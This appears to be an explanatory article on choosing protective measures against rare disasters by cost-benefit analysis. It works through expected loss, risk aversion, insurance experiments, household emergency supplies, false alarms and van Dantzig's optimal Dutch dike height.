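# Choosing protective measures against rare disasters by cost and benefit

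## The all-or-nothing argument and how to test it

Households, firms and governments can make disasters less likely or less harmful by fitting smoke alarms, raising dikes, locking cockpit doors or searching the sky for asteroids. These precautions cost money every year, but in most years the disasters they guard against don't happen. The usual way to choose among them is cost-benefit analysis, which compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents on average. US presidents have required federal agencies to analyse major policy decisions in this way for more than 40 years, as Robinson recounts in *Guidance Is Not Enough* (2025).

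Some people argue that there are too many unlikely disasters to guard against them all, so there is no sense in guarding against any. This is the all-or-nothing argument. Testing it requires defining two terms. A *hazard* is a kind of harmful event, such as a flood or a hijacking. A *measure* is an action that lowers a hazard's probability or the loss it causes.

### The argument in steps

A homeowner who refuses to buy a smoke alarm because it does not stop floods is reasoning in this way. Written out in full, the argument runs:

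1. No affordable set of measures covers every hazard.
2. A measure is worth taking only as part of a set that covers every hazard.
3. So no measure is worth taking.

The homeowner is right that no affordable set of measures covers everything, but the conclusion follows only if partial protection is worthless. The homeowner never states that assumption, and it is hard to believe once stated. A smoke alarm wakes a sleeping family just as well in a house on a flood plain as in one on a hill. The danger of flooding is a reason to consider flood insurance, but it doesn't make the alarm less useful.

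The economist Harold Demsetz described a closely related mistake in a 1969 essay and called it the nirvana approach. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) quotes his account at length. People who take this approach look for differences between an ideal arrangement and a real one, and if they find any, they conclude that the real one is inefficient. Demsetz preferred to compare real arrangements with one another. He accepted that an ideal could serve as a standard, provided that people compared every practical alternative with it and chose the one that came closest.

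Demsetz was responding to Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that free markets adjust to risk incompletely. One of Arrow's reasons was that insurers leave some risks uncovered because insured people take less care, a problem known as moral hazard. Demsetz answered that moral hazard is a cost of providing insurance like any other. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) quotes his comparison with iron ore. Mining companies leave some ore in the ground because it costs too much to dig out, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that. Protection against risk can likewise be incomplete and still be the best available.

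Like Demsetz's opponents, the homeowner compares a real option, a smoke alarm, with complete protection that nobody can buy, and then goes without any protection. But Demsetz's point does not show that every missing protection is justified. He only supposed, for the sake of argument, that certain missing contracts for shifting risk would cost more than they were worth. The Fraser Institute chapter goes further and treats their absence as a market success. That inference is too quick for disasters, since a family may lack a smoke alarm because it weighed the price against the danger or because nobody thought about it.

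Part of the argument's appeal may be emotional. In *Pseudoinefficacy*, Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga (2015) gave 94 Swedish students 70 kronor each and asked if they would donate some of it. Students who read about one hungry child gave 26.5 kronor on average, while those who read about two, only one of whom would receive the money, gave 20.2. In a later experiment, 543 Americans rated the "warm glow" they would expect from helping children, from 0 to 100. The average for helping one child was 54.9 when no other child appeared, 50.8 when there was one other child they could not help, and 47.1 when there were six. In both experiments, helping the one child did the same good regardless of how many others were left out. The effect is modest, since individual answers varied widely, with a standard deviation above 30 points, and charity differs from buying an alarm.

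### Expected loss and net benefit

The *expected loss* from a hazard is its probability multiplied by the loss if it happens, usually per year. A yearly chance of 1 in 100 of losing $20,000 is an expected loss of $200 a year. A measure's *expected benefit* is the amount by which it reduces the expected loss. Its *net benefit* is the expected benefit minus the measure's cost, and its *benefit-cost ratio* is the expected benefit divided by that cost. A measure is worth its cost when its net benefit is above zero or, equivalently, when its ratio is above 1.

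Net benefit and benefit-cost ratio can rank measures differently. A $1 measure that prevents $10 of expected loss has a ratio of 10 and a net benefit of $9, while a $100 measure that prevents $300 has a ratio of 3 and a net benefit of $200. Someone who can afford both should buy both. The ratio is useful when the budget can't cover every measure whose benefit exceeds its cost, because it measures the expected loss prevented per dollar.

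These definitions make it possible to check whether partial protection is worthless. Suppose a household faces hazards numbered 1 to n, with yearly probabilities p and losses L. If it buys nothing, its expected loss is

p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ.

Now it buys a measure against hazard 1, which costs c and lowers the probability from p₁ to q₁. Its spending and expected loss together come to

c + q₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ.

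The measure's net benefit to the household is the difference between the two lines, (p₁ − q₁)L₁ − c. The terms for hazards 2 to n appear in both lines and cancel, so the net benefit does not depend on how many other hazards the household has left uncovered.

The result holds even if hazards tend to strike together, as storms and power cuts do, because expected losses add up whether or not the events are connected. But the loss that one measure prevents must not depend on which other measures the household has bought, or on which other hazards it has not protected against. When this condition is met, a measure can be worth taking even if the household doesn't take the complete set, so the all-or-nothing argument fails.

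### Three hazards and four measures

A small example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of measures matters. Hazard A has a yearly probability of 1 in 100 and would cost the household $20,000. Hazard B has a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 and would cost $500,000. Hazard C has a yearly probability of 1 in a million and would cost $5 million. The household can buy four measures. Two of them protect against hazard A, and the second of these makes sense only after the first.

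| Measure | Yearly cost | Expected loss from the hazard | Share of original risk removed | Expected benefit | Net benefit | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first step | $20 | $200 | 50% | $100 | $80 | 5 |
| A, further step | $60 | $200 | 20% | $40 | −$20 | 0.67 |
| B | $50 | $500 | 20% | $100 | $50 | 2 |
| C | $100 | $5 | 90% | $4.50 | −$95.50 | 0.045 |

Spending on hazard A has *diminishing returns*, meaning that each further unit of spending prevents less harm than the last. The first $20 prevents $5 of expected loss per dollar, and the next $60 prevents 67 cents per dollar. The measure against hazard C removes nine-tenths of the risk, a much larger share than any of the other three measures, but the expected loss from hazard C is very small to begin with.

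The household needs a rule for *screening*, or deciding what is worth acting on. It can screen the hazards and buy every available measure against those it picks, or it can screen the measures one by one.

| What the household buys | Yearly cost | Expected benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Everything | $230 | $244.50 | $14.50 |
| Everything against the likeliest hazard (A) | $80 | $140 | $60 |
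| Everything against the hazard with the largest loss (C) | $100 | $4.50 | −$95.50 |
| Everything against the hazard with the largest expected loss (B) | $50 | $100 | $50 |
| Everything against A and B | $130 | $240 | $110 |
| Only the measures that pay | $70 | $200 | $130 |

Buying everything beats buying nothing, but only because the gains from two good purchases outweigh the losses from two bad ones. Covering only hazard A because it is the most likely nets $60, since the household wastes money on the further step against A and misses the cheap measure against B. No choice of whole hazards does as well as judging each measure separately. Even covering both A and B, the sensible choice, nets $20 less, because some spending against a hazard can be well worth it when the next $60 is not.

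The best choice also leaves most of the danger in place. It cuts the household's total expected loss from $705 a year to $505, which is 72 per cent of the original. Someone who accepts the all-or-nothing argument could call that a failure, but buying all four measures would still leave an expected loss of $460.50, and the further reduction of $44.50 would cost an extra $160.

People can screen only the measures they have thought of, so they can do the arithmetic correctly and still decide poorly if their list omits the best measure. Berger, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *The Five Neglects*, call the failure to consider promising options "solution neglect". They cite a survey of homeowners in American floodplains, most of whom thought only of technological fixes and overlooked insurance, warning systems and changes in land use.

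### Risk aversion and the value of a life

Expected loss treats losing $500,000 as exactly 25 times as bad as losing $20,000, but it is much worse than that for a family whose savings could cover only the smaller loss. Expected utility theory allows for this by assigning each outcome a utility, a number for how good the outcome is for the person. It weights each utility by the outcome's probability and recommends the option with the highest total. A person is risk-averse when each additional dollar adds less utility than the one before, so each dollar lost hurts more as the person gets closer to ruin. Berger and colleagues point out that accounting for risk aversion tends to raise the value of preventing extreme losses.

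The size of the correction depends on how much of a person's wealth is at stake. Suppose the household owns $600,000 and its utility rises with the logarithm of its wealth, so each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. Its *willingness to pay*, the most it would give up for a benefit, is then about $102 a year for the first step against hazard A, instead of $100. For the measure against hazard B it is about $214 instead of $100, because that hazard would take five-sixths of the household's wealth. The further step against A is worth about $41, which still does not justify spending $60. Risk aversion can make an otherwise poor purchase worthwhile when the loss would be ruinous, but it is not a reason to buy nothing.

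Uncovered hazards can affect how much protection against another hazard is worth. Eeckhoudt and Hammitt (2001), in *Background Risks and the Value of a Statistical Life*, examined what people would pay to reduce one risk of death while other risks to their lives or finances remain. Under assumptions the paper treats as reasonable, these background risks lower the amount. Large ones can lower it substantially, while small ones have a negligible effect. This partly supports the all-or-nothing argument, because someone in grave danger may have reason to spend less on guarding against a minor one. For most people in most years, though, the rare disasters they leave uncovered are small background risks.

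To compare deaths with damaged houses, analysts have to value both in dollars. Governments use the *value of a statistical life*, the dollar value of preventing one expected death, which economists estimate from what people pay for small reductions in risk. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), in a version effective from March 2026, sets it at $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as their base year. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million, and it has increased because prices and real incomes have risen.

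If 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, one of them will die on average. Valuing that expected death at $14.2 million means valuing the removal of each person's risk at $142, not putting a price on a particular person. A rule that removed the risk for $50 per person would therefore pass the test, while one that cost $500 per person would fail unless it brought other benefits.

### Too large to plan for, or too terrible to ignore

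Two other positions compete with this way of choosing. The security technologist Bruce Schneier has defended one of them and attacked the other.

*Disaster Planning Is Critical, but Pick a Reasonable Disaster* (Schneier, 2007) responds to advice that companies prepare for a bird flu pandemic. The analyst firm Gartner had told them to store 42 gallons of water for every data-centre employee, enough for a six-week quarantine. Schneier thought a pandemic was the wrong disaster for a company to plan for. He argued that some disasters are too small or too common to deserve a plan, and others are too large or too rare. The upper limit depends on the planner. A family can store food for a hurricane that cuts off services for a few days, but not for a flood that cuts them off for months. A company can prepare to lose a data centre, but not for an epidemic that kills a third of the population. After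 a disaster on that scale, the economy and the laws would be so different that nobody could know beforehand what a plan should contain.

A blogger had accused Schneier of using "the nuclear war argument for doing nothing", and he replied that this was almost right. He thinks governments should worry about pandemics, nuclear war and meteor strikes, while organisations do best with a set of generic plans and the flexibility to improvise. So he is not making the all-or-nothing argument, and much of his case can be restated in the terms above. For example, a closet full of water would reduce a company's loss in a plague like the Black Death by so little that it could hardly be worth its price.

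The weakness in Schneier's argument is that he sorts hazards by size before looking at the measures. He expected a bird flu pandemic to bring either a few weeks of staff absences or a disaster so large that a company's concerns would hardly matter, with "not much in between". The Covid-19 pandemic, though not a bird flu, fell in between. It disrupted businesses for many months, but society did not collapse, and companies that had already equipped their staff to work from home benefited.

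The opposite position is to act on any disaster someone can imagine. Schneier's 2010 essay *Worst-Case Thinking* describes people who picture the worst possible outcome and then act as if it were certain. He objected that they look at only half of the cost-benefit equation, and that they expect anyone proposing an action to prove the nightmare impossible. Their method can also support opposite conclusions. A new nuclear plant could melt down, but without it a country could run short of power and collapse into anarchy. The method also rewards ignorance, because the less people know about a danger, the more they can imagine. In the three-hazard example, a worst-case thinker would treat hazard C as certain, so a $100 measure would seem to prevent a $4.5 million loss. The other measures would look like bargains for the same reason, and the household would buy all four.

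People do seem prone to this. Berger and colleagues describe an experiment that asked law students what they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The risk was 1 in 100,000 for some students and 1 in a million for others. When the description was unemotional, students would pay more to remove the larger risk. When it emphasized the gruesome details of the death, they would pay about the same for both.

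Several commenters on Schneier's essay defended worst-case planning. One argued that nobody has a probability distribution for nearly unique events, and that inventing one is worse than admitting ignorance. Another cited the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States as the kind of failure that planners dismiss as unrealistic until it happens. A third observed that improbable disasters often resemble more probable ones, so preparing for the likelier event may cover the rarer one at almost no extra cost. This third point fits cost-benefit reasoning, because a measure's expected benefit is the sum of its expected benefits across all the hazards it affects. That is another reason to sort measures rather than hazards. The other two replies are good reasons to put extreme events on the list, but they don't help in a case like the nuclear plant, where acting and not acting could each lead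 to disaster.

### Where the argument might still hold

The case against all-or-nothing has so far depended on two assumptions that don't always hold: that measures work independently, and that a household can compare them without time or effort. If the time and trouble of working through the list are worth more than $130 to the household, it does better to ignore the list. Some protections are only as good as their weakest part, such as a dike with one low stretch that lets water through. Terrorists, unlike floods, can switch to another target when a government protects the first. Measures against very large catastrophes can change one another's value, because each may use a noticeable share of a society's total resources.

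Cost-benefit analysis has problems too, most commonly unreliable estimates. One way to deal with them is to calculate a measure's *break-even probability*, the probability of the event at which the expected benefit equals the cost. For the measure against hazard B it is 1 in 2,000, so the measure would still break even if the household had overestimated the danger by a factor of two. For the measure against hazard C it is 1 in 45,000, about 22 times the assumed probability. An underestimate that large would be surprising for house fires, but not for an event that has never happened.

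Official analyses can also be incomplete. Robinson notes that the analyses of many major US regulations lack reasonably complete estimates of benefits and costs, and that some contain no quantitative estimate of benefits. Feldscher (2026) reports in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the US Environmental Protection Agency is giving up its long-standing practice of calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets pollution limits. If an agency misapplies the method by counting what a rule costs but not the illness it prevents, even a very good rule can appear to lose money.

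Very small probabilities raise a doubt about the method itself. If someone tells the household that hazard C would destroy $5 trillion rather than $5 million, the expected benefit of the $100 measure rises from $4.50 to $4.5 million. By this calculation, the measure is worth buying at any price below that, even though the hazard is no more likely than before.

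## Household supplies and disaster insurance

The household in the three-hazard example knew the probability of every hazard and the price of every measure. Real households have to find these out. If that takes more time and attention than the protection is likely to be worth, a sensible person might ignore rare hazards without doing any arithmetic. This would be a better defence of doing nothing than the all-or-nothing argument, because it doesn't depend on partial protection being worthless. Insurance is a good way to test this defence, since researchers can tell people the odds and the price and then see whether they buy.

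### Likely small losses and unlikely large ones

Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977), in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, examined insurance choices in a series of laboratory studies. Theil (2000), in *To Insure or not to Insure?*, describes the basic game. Participants imagined drawing a ball from each of six urns. Each urn held 1,000 balls, and a player who drew a blue one lost points unless they had bought insurance for 1 point. One urn had a single blue ball, with a loss of 1,000 points, and another had 250 blue balls, with a loss of 4 points. The expected loss was 1 point in every urn, the same as the premium. The researchers told participants to aim for the fewest negative points.

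A player who cared only about the average result would have had no reason to either buy or refuse insurance. A risk-averse player would have bought it every time and valued it most against the 1,000-point loss. But Slovic and colleagues found that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. Because imaginary urns are very different from real property, the research group also built a computer game in which players ran a farm. *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1977) reports that players spent five hours choosing crops, fertilisers and insurance for each year, and were paid according to their earnings in the game. They also preferred to insure against the likelier, smaller losses.

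Slovic and colleagues discussed two explanations, both contrary to traditional utility theory. One is a utility function that is convex over losses, which means that each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. Suppose the pain of a loss grows with its square root. Paying the 1-point premium then causes 1 unit of pain for certain. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000 points causes only 0.03 units on average, and a 1-in-4 chance of losing 4 points causes 0.5. The premium is more painful than the risk in both cases, but by a wider margin for the large loss. This is consistent with people's preference for insuring against the small, likely loss, but it doesn't explain why anyone bought that insurance.

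The other explanation is that people refuse to protect themselves against a loss whose probability is below some threshold. *Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2010) describes experiments, published by Howard Kunreuther and others in 1978, that made the loss rarer and larger while keeping the expected loss constant. Below a certain probability, insurance purchases dropped sharply, whether the premium was fair, subsidised or higher than fair. Participants said they were disinclined to worry about unlikely hazards. Kunreuther and Slovic found this understandable, because people have a "finite reservoir of concern" and could not lead productive lives if they worried about every remote threat. Participants also tended to view insurance as an investment, so a policy that rarely paid out looked like a waste of money.

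Later researchers did not always get the same result. Theil gave 118 students in Vienna similar choices, but used money instead of points and stated the odds as losses per thousand instead of balls in an urn. These students preferred to insure against the rare, large losses.

| Chance of loss | Loss in the urn game (premium 1) | Loss in Theil's version (premium 100) | Theil's students who preferred insurance |
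|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 59.8% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 200 | 20,000 | 59.0% |
| 10 in 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 57.3% |
| 50 in 1,000 | 20 | 2,000 | 41.9% |
| 100 in 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 250 in 1,000 | 4 | 400 | 28.2% |

Theil then combined these answers with those of three earlier groups, 491 people in all, and concluded that the original preference was an artefact of how the researchers had presented the losses and the odds. But only the 1977 group played for points and only the Vienna students saw odds per thousand, so the comparison can't separate the effects of presentation from other differences between the groups. The experiments therefore don't settle whether people generally prefer to insure small losses. They do show that many people decline fair insurance against a rare, large loss, as about 40 per cent did even in Vienna.

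Averages can also hide a split between people who would pay nothing for insurance and people who would pay a lot. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, asked participants to bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, at probabilities from 0.01 to 0.9. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 0.01, where some participants bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss of 4 cents. The researchers then raised the loss to $40 and found a similar split, which persisted over 50 rounds. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* describes the same pattern in an experiment with large sums at stake, where many participants would pay nothing and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the odds were vague, fewer people refused to pay, and those willing to pay offered more.

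The people who bid nothing behaved as the threshold explanation predicts. Those who bid many times the expected loss resemble the worst-case thinkers whom Schneier criticised, although some may just have been very risk-averse. Advice to worry more about rare disasters would help the first group but make things worse for the second.

### When it pays not to look

Homeowners know much less than participants in an experiment. Kunreuther and Slovic describe a survey of 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas of the United States and 1,006 in earthquake-prone areas of California. Many knew nothing about the available insurance or had the facts wrong, and many had little idea how likely a disaster was or how much damage it might do. A large number of uninsured homeowners expected no federal aid after a disaster, so counting on such aid does not explain why they were uninsured.

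Such ignorance can be rational, as Kunreuther and Pauly (2004) argued in *Neglecting Disaster*. Their 2001 draft, *Ignoring Disaster*, sets out the model in detail. A person has wealth W and knows that a disaster would cost them L. They don't know the probability p of the disaster or the premium z that insurers charge for each dollar of cover. Insurers do know p, and they add a margin for expenses and profit, so that z = p(1 + λ), where λ is the margin as a share of the expected loss. By paying a fixed search cost S, in money or effort, the person can learn both p and z. They have three options:

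1. **Ignore insurance.** If the probability is p, the person's expected utility is pU(W − L) + (1 − p)U(W), where U is the utility of a given amount of wealth. Since the person doesn't know p, they average this over all the values they think possible, giving more weight to the likelier ones.
2. **Buy at once.** The person guesses the probability and takes the first policy they find. This saves the search cost but risks paying too much.
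3. **Search first.** The person pays S, learns p and z, and then chooses the amount of cover I, between zero and L, that makes pU(W − S − L + I − zI) + (1 − p)U(W − S − zI) as large as possible. They cannot know beforehand what they will learn, so they find the best choice for each combination of p and z and average the results.

Researching disaster insurance is rational only if it beats both buying at once and ignoring insurance. Buying at once is best for someone who trusts insurers to charge a modest margin, since the price then already reflects the risk. Ignoring insurance is best when the research takes a lot of time or money, or when the person expects the policy to be overpriced. Even a ruinous disaster may not be worth researching if its expected loss is small.

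In an invented example, a household with $600,000 and the logarithmic utility used earlier could lose $200,000 in a flood. It thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its house is low-risk, with a yearly flood probability of 1 in 10,000, and a 10 per cent chance that it is high-risk, with a yearly probability of 1 in 500. A government programme sells full cover to every house in the district for a subsidised $250 a year, so the household cannot tell its risk from the price. Finding out would take an afternoon, which the household values at $50.

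Full cover is worth about $24 a year to a low-risk household and $486 to a high-risk one. To a household that doesn't know which it is, cover is worth about $71, so buying at once for $250 would be a mistake. If the household checks its risk first, there is a 10 per cent chance that it will find the risk is high, buy the policy and gain $236. Otherwise it will buy nothing, as it would have done without checking. Checking is therefore worth a tenth of $236, or about $24. That is less than the cost of the afternoon it would take, so the household does better to neither check nor buy, even though there is a 10 per cent chance that the policy is worth more to it than the price.

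The answer changes if the information becomes cheaper or more useful.

| Situation | Value of looking | Cost of looking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hazard, one year | $24 | $50 | Ignore |
| The city posts each household its flood risk | $24 | $5 | Look |
| One search covers three hazards like this one | $71 | $50 | Look |
| The answer stays valid for ten years | $236 | $50 | Look |

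The last row is a serious problem for rational neglect, because few people need to reassess their flood risk every year. In this example, the search pays for itself during the third year. If the answer is valid for only one year, the household should search only if it thinks there is at least a 21 per cent chance that its house is high-risk, but a chance of about 2 per cent is enough if the answer stays valid for ten years.

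A search cost therefore produces a threshold without any error of reasoning, but it cannot fully explain what people do. Participants in the urn game knew the odds without having to search, and many still refused insurance against the largest losses. Kunreuther and Slovic also found homeowners who had firm ideas about premiums and expected losses but often made decisions that did not fit expected utility theory. Nobody would work out the best policy for every combination of probability and premium just to avoid looking at a flood map, because the calculation takes more effort than looking. At most, people follow a rough habit that gives similar results.

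Field evidence suggests that a lack of information affects whether people buy insurance. In *Do Disaster Experience and Knowledge Affect Insurance Take-up Decisions?* (2015), Cai and Song offered farmers real weather insurance. Playing an insurance game beforehand raised take-up by 46 per cent, and telling farmers the probability of a disaster also had a strong positive effect. Among farmers who received both, the information had a greater effect than experiencing disasters in the game. *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events* reports a web-based experiment in which participants were told the probability of a hurricane and the damage it would do. Sixty-three per cent made choices consistent with expected utility theory, though they may have followed some other rule.

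### What the cost of searching can excuse

The model can justify leaving a hazard uninvestigated, but not refusing a measure that a household already knows to be cheap and effective. Suppose the household in the example learns from a letter that its house is high-risk. It no longer has to pay $50 to find out, and if it still declines the policy, it gives up $236 a year. The model also doesn't justify a homeowner's refusal of a smoke alarm, because the homeowner has nothing left to investigate.

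The argument also does not apply to every hazard. Learning the local landslide risk may not be worth an afternoon, but that is no reason to ignore a fire risk the household already understands. People have a limited capacity for concern, as Kunreuther and Slovic describe, so households have good reason to ignore many remote threats. They also have reason to choose carefully which threats to think about, and to start with measures that someone else has already assessed.

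An insurer or a city can often research risk more efficiently than individual households can, because it can study a flood plain once and tell thousands of them the result. A lender can require insurance as a condition of a mortgage, so that the borrower is covered without having to study the risk. This requirement also reaches people who would ignore information about their risk, but it makes low-risk households pay for cover they don't need unless the premium reflects their risk.

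Information about a risk can also be more effective when it covers a longer period. Kunreuther and Slovic report that describing risks this way raised the perceived probability of disaster in the laboratory. For example, a flood with a yearly probability of 1 in 100 has a 22 per cent chance of happening at least once in 25 years. Insurance is no better a buy over the longer period, because the household would also pay 25 premiums, so the description helps only people who would otherwise have treated 1 in 100 as zero.

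### One kit for many hazards

Stored supplies are useful in many disasters, so a household can decide whether to buy them without studying each one. In a blog post, *Disasters* (2020), Jeff Kaufman argues that most people who can afford it should be able to manage for about two weeks without outside help. He guesses that fewer than 5 per cent could. His basic list is about 15 gallons of water per person, extra food that the household eats and replaces, and a reserve of daily medicines. He estimates only about a 2 per cent chance that he will ever need his stored water, but thinks it is worth having because it is cheap and would matter a great deal if he did need it.

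Kaufman also disputes a claim related to the all-or-nothing argument, that preparation is useless because a nuclear strike would kill everyone anyway. Most disasters, even nuclear ones, would not kill everyone, and many people would survive the first days and then need to stay indoors. He adds that people judge preparation by their experience of local emergencies such as house fires, after which insurers pay and neighbours help, but in a regional disaster the neighbours need help too.

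He does not do the calculation, and at 2 per cent the costs and benefits are closer than his argument suggests. Suppose a kit for two people costs $10 a year, or $500 over 50 years, because the household stores water in reusable containers and eats the food before it spoils. With a 2 per cent chance of ever being used, the kit breaks even if it prevents $25,000 of harm when the disaster comes. Water and tinned food seem unlikely to prevent that much harm unless lives are at stake. The US government values preventing one expected death at $14.2 million, so the kit would have to save one life in about 570 such disasters to break even. This seems plausible where someone depends on daily medicine, but less so for a healthy couple in a mild climate.

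Supplies are much easier to justify once the household also counts smaller disruptions, which are far more common than the disasters Kaufman had in mind. The figures below are also invented.

| Hazard | Yearly probability | Loss the kit would prevent | Expected benefit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated tap water | 1 in 100 | $300 | $3 |
| Storm that cuts off power and roads | 1 in 250 | $1,500 | $6 |
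| Epidemic that keeps people at home | 1 in 500 | $2,000 | $4 |
| Major earthquake | 1 in 2,000 | $8,000 | $4 |
| Chemical or nuclear accident | 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 | $1 |
| All five | | | $18 |

None of these five hazards alone justifies spending $10 a year, so a household that assessed each one separately would not buy the kit, even though its net benefit is $8 a year. Screening the kit against all five hazards together avoids this mistake.

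It also reduces the need for exact probabilities. Even if the true probability of an earthquake is zero, the kit still prevents $14 of expected loss. The kit would also pay for itself if the household left out the storm, the largest entry. But this holds only when the errors are separate. If the household has overestimated how useful stored water is, every row is too high, and the kit costs more than it saves once the figures exceed 1.8 times their true values.

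Insurance can combine hazards in the same way. Kunreuther and Pauly argue that a policy covering several kinds of damage can bring their total probability above the level at which people start to take notice. In the 1930s American insurers began selling an "extended coverage" policy, which added perils such as tornadoes, explosions, riots and hail to fire insurance. Few people bought it until a hurricane struck New England in 1938. Many homeowners then wanted the extra cover, many banks required it for a mortgage, and it later became part of the standard homeowner's policy.

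Combined policies also appeal to people because they feel complete. Kunreuther and Pauly cite a survey about an insect spray that caused 30 poisonings for every 10,000 bottles sold. People would pay about $2 more for a spray with half the risk but $8 more for one with no risk. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, found a similar effect by changing only the wording. They told some students that a vaccine protected half of the people who took it against a disease, and 40 per cent said they would get vaccinated. They told other students that the disease had two equally common strains and that the vaccine gave complete protection against one of them. Of these students, 57 per cent said they would get vaccinated, although in both cases the vaccine cut the risk of illness from 20 to 10 per cent. A preference for complete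 protection may partly explain the appeal of the all-or-nothing argument, but here it led more people to accept partial protection when the researchers described it as complete protection against one strain.

Insurers usually leave floods and earthquakes out of the standard policy because these disasters hit many customers at once. An Illinois company that began selling flood insurance in 1897 suffered huge losses in floods two years later. In California, the law required insurers to offer earthquake cover with homeowners' policies. After the Northridge earthquake of 1994, they feared that another earthquake would ruin them, and ninety per cent of them stopped or restricted sales of new homeowners' policies. Water stored in the basement doesn't have this problem, because a household can use it however many others are in trouble.

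### False alarms and quiet years

People who prepare for disasters that never come lose time and money and may look foolish, while those who wait usually find that nothing happens. Over the years people learn to wait, and they can defend the habit as sound reasoning because every false alarm is evidence that the next warning may be false too.

False alarms are evidence that warnings are unreliable, but a warning can be wrong most of the time and still be worth heeding. Suppose leaving home for two days costs a family $400, and leaving before a real disaster would spare it $20,000 of harm on average. The break-even probability is 1 in 50, so the family should leave if at least one warning in 50 is genuine. If one in 20 is genuine, the family still has a 36 per cent chance of seeing 20 false alarms in a row, so such a run is poor evidence that warnings are worthless. A run of 100 would happen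 less than 1 per cent of the time at that rate, and would give the family good reason to trust the warnings less.

Years without any disaster or warning are even weaker evidence. Suppose a household thinks the yearly probability of a severe flood is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. After 20 years without a flood, it should lower its confidence in the higher figure only from 50 per cent to about 45 per cent, although most people would find two decades of personal experience very persuasive. This may also be why practice did not remove the split that McClelland and colleagues found, since at a probability of 0.01, about three in five runs of 50 rounds pass without a loss.

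A good driving record can be misleading. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein point out that bad drivers make trip after trip without an accident and take this as proof of their skill. In the United States at the time, a person's chance of a fatal accident on any one trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, and fewer than 20 per cent of motorists wore seat belts. Over a lifetime of about 40,000 trips, the chance of dying in an accident was 1 per cent and the chance of at least one disabling injury was 33 per cent. People asked to consider these lifetime figures responded more favourably to seat belts than people who thought about one trip at a time.

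It is less clear how long such information keeps its effect. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) cites evidence that people ignore stated probabilities when they make the same decision repeatedly and see the results each time. Homeowners who renew a flood policy every year are in that position, and each year without a flood can make the last premium look wasted.

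This favors measures that a household takes once over those that need a fresh decision at every warning. A family deciding whether to evacuate must judge each alarm, and may judge badly after many false ones. A family with two weeks of food and water can stay at home during a doubtful warning at no extra cost, and if the warning proves false, it still has the supplies for next time.

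## Dutch dikes

A government can build a dike to almost any height, whereas a family either fits a smoke alarm or goes without. Every extra centimetre of dike costs money and makes a flood less likely, but no height rules one out completely. A wide range of heights would have a net benefit above zero, so checking for that doesn't settle how high to build.

A flood in the Netherlands in February 1953 killed 1,800 people and cost the country about 10 per cent of its gross domestic product, according to Kind's *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*. Until then, engineers had strengthened dikes mainly from practical experience, without aiming for a particular level of safety. After the flood, the government set up a Delta Committee, and in 1956 one of its members, the mathematician David van Dantzig, published a method for finding the best dike height. TU Delft's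 *Optimization Example* presents a simplified version using the committee's figures for South Holland.

### The best height

Van Dantzig looked for the height at which the cost of building and the expected loss from all future floods add up to the smallest total. The calculation needs these quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning | South Holland |
|---|---|---|
| h | Height of the dike after the work | To be found |
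| h₀ | Height before the work | 3.25 m |
| A | Height at which the formula for flood probability starts, with a value of 1 | 1.96 m |
| B | Extra height that divides the flood probability by about 2.72 | 0.33 m |
| D | Loss if the land floods | 24.2 billion guilders |
| r′ | Interest rate minus the growth rate of the loss, per year | 0.015 |
| I₀ | Fixed cost of starting the work | 110 million guilders |
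| I | Cost of each metre of extra height | 40.1 million guilders |

The derivation has five steps.

1. **Flood probability.** Van Dantzig assumed that the land floods only when the water rises above the top of the dike. Extreme water levels on the Dutch coast roughly follow an exponential curve, so the yearly flood probability is P = exp(−(h − A)/B). With B at 0.33 m, every 76 cm of extra height makes a flood ten times less likely.
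2. **Future losses.** The expected loss is PD a year. Interest makes a future loss count for less today, while growing wealth makes it larger, and r′ combines the two effects. An expected loss that continues for ever is worth PD/r′ today, so at 1.5 per cent each guilder of yearly loss counts as 67 guilders now.
3. **Total cost.** Adding the cost of building gives C = I₀ + I·(h − h₀) + (D/r′)·exp(−(h − A)/B).
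4. **Where to stop.** Raising the dike slightly costs I per metre and saves PD/(B·r′) per metre. The saving shrinks as the dike gets higher, while the cost per metre stays the same. The total is therefore lowest where the two are equal, at I = PD/(B·r′).
5. **Solution.** Rearranging gives the best flood probability, P = I·B·r′/D. The best height follows from the first step: h = A − B·ln P, where ln is the natural logarithm.

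For South Holland, the best probability is 40.1 million × 0.33 × 0.015 ÷ 24.2 billion, or about 1 in 125,000 a year. This corresponds to a dike height of 5.83 m. Van Dantzig recommended about 6 m.

The formula means that at the best height, the expected loss that remains each year, PD, equals the yearly cost, at rate r′, of raising the dike by another B metres. In South Holland, both are about 198,000 guilders. Doubling the wealth behind the dike halves the best flood probability, and doubling the building cost per metre doubles it.

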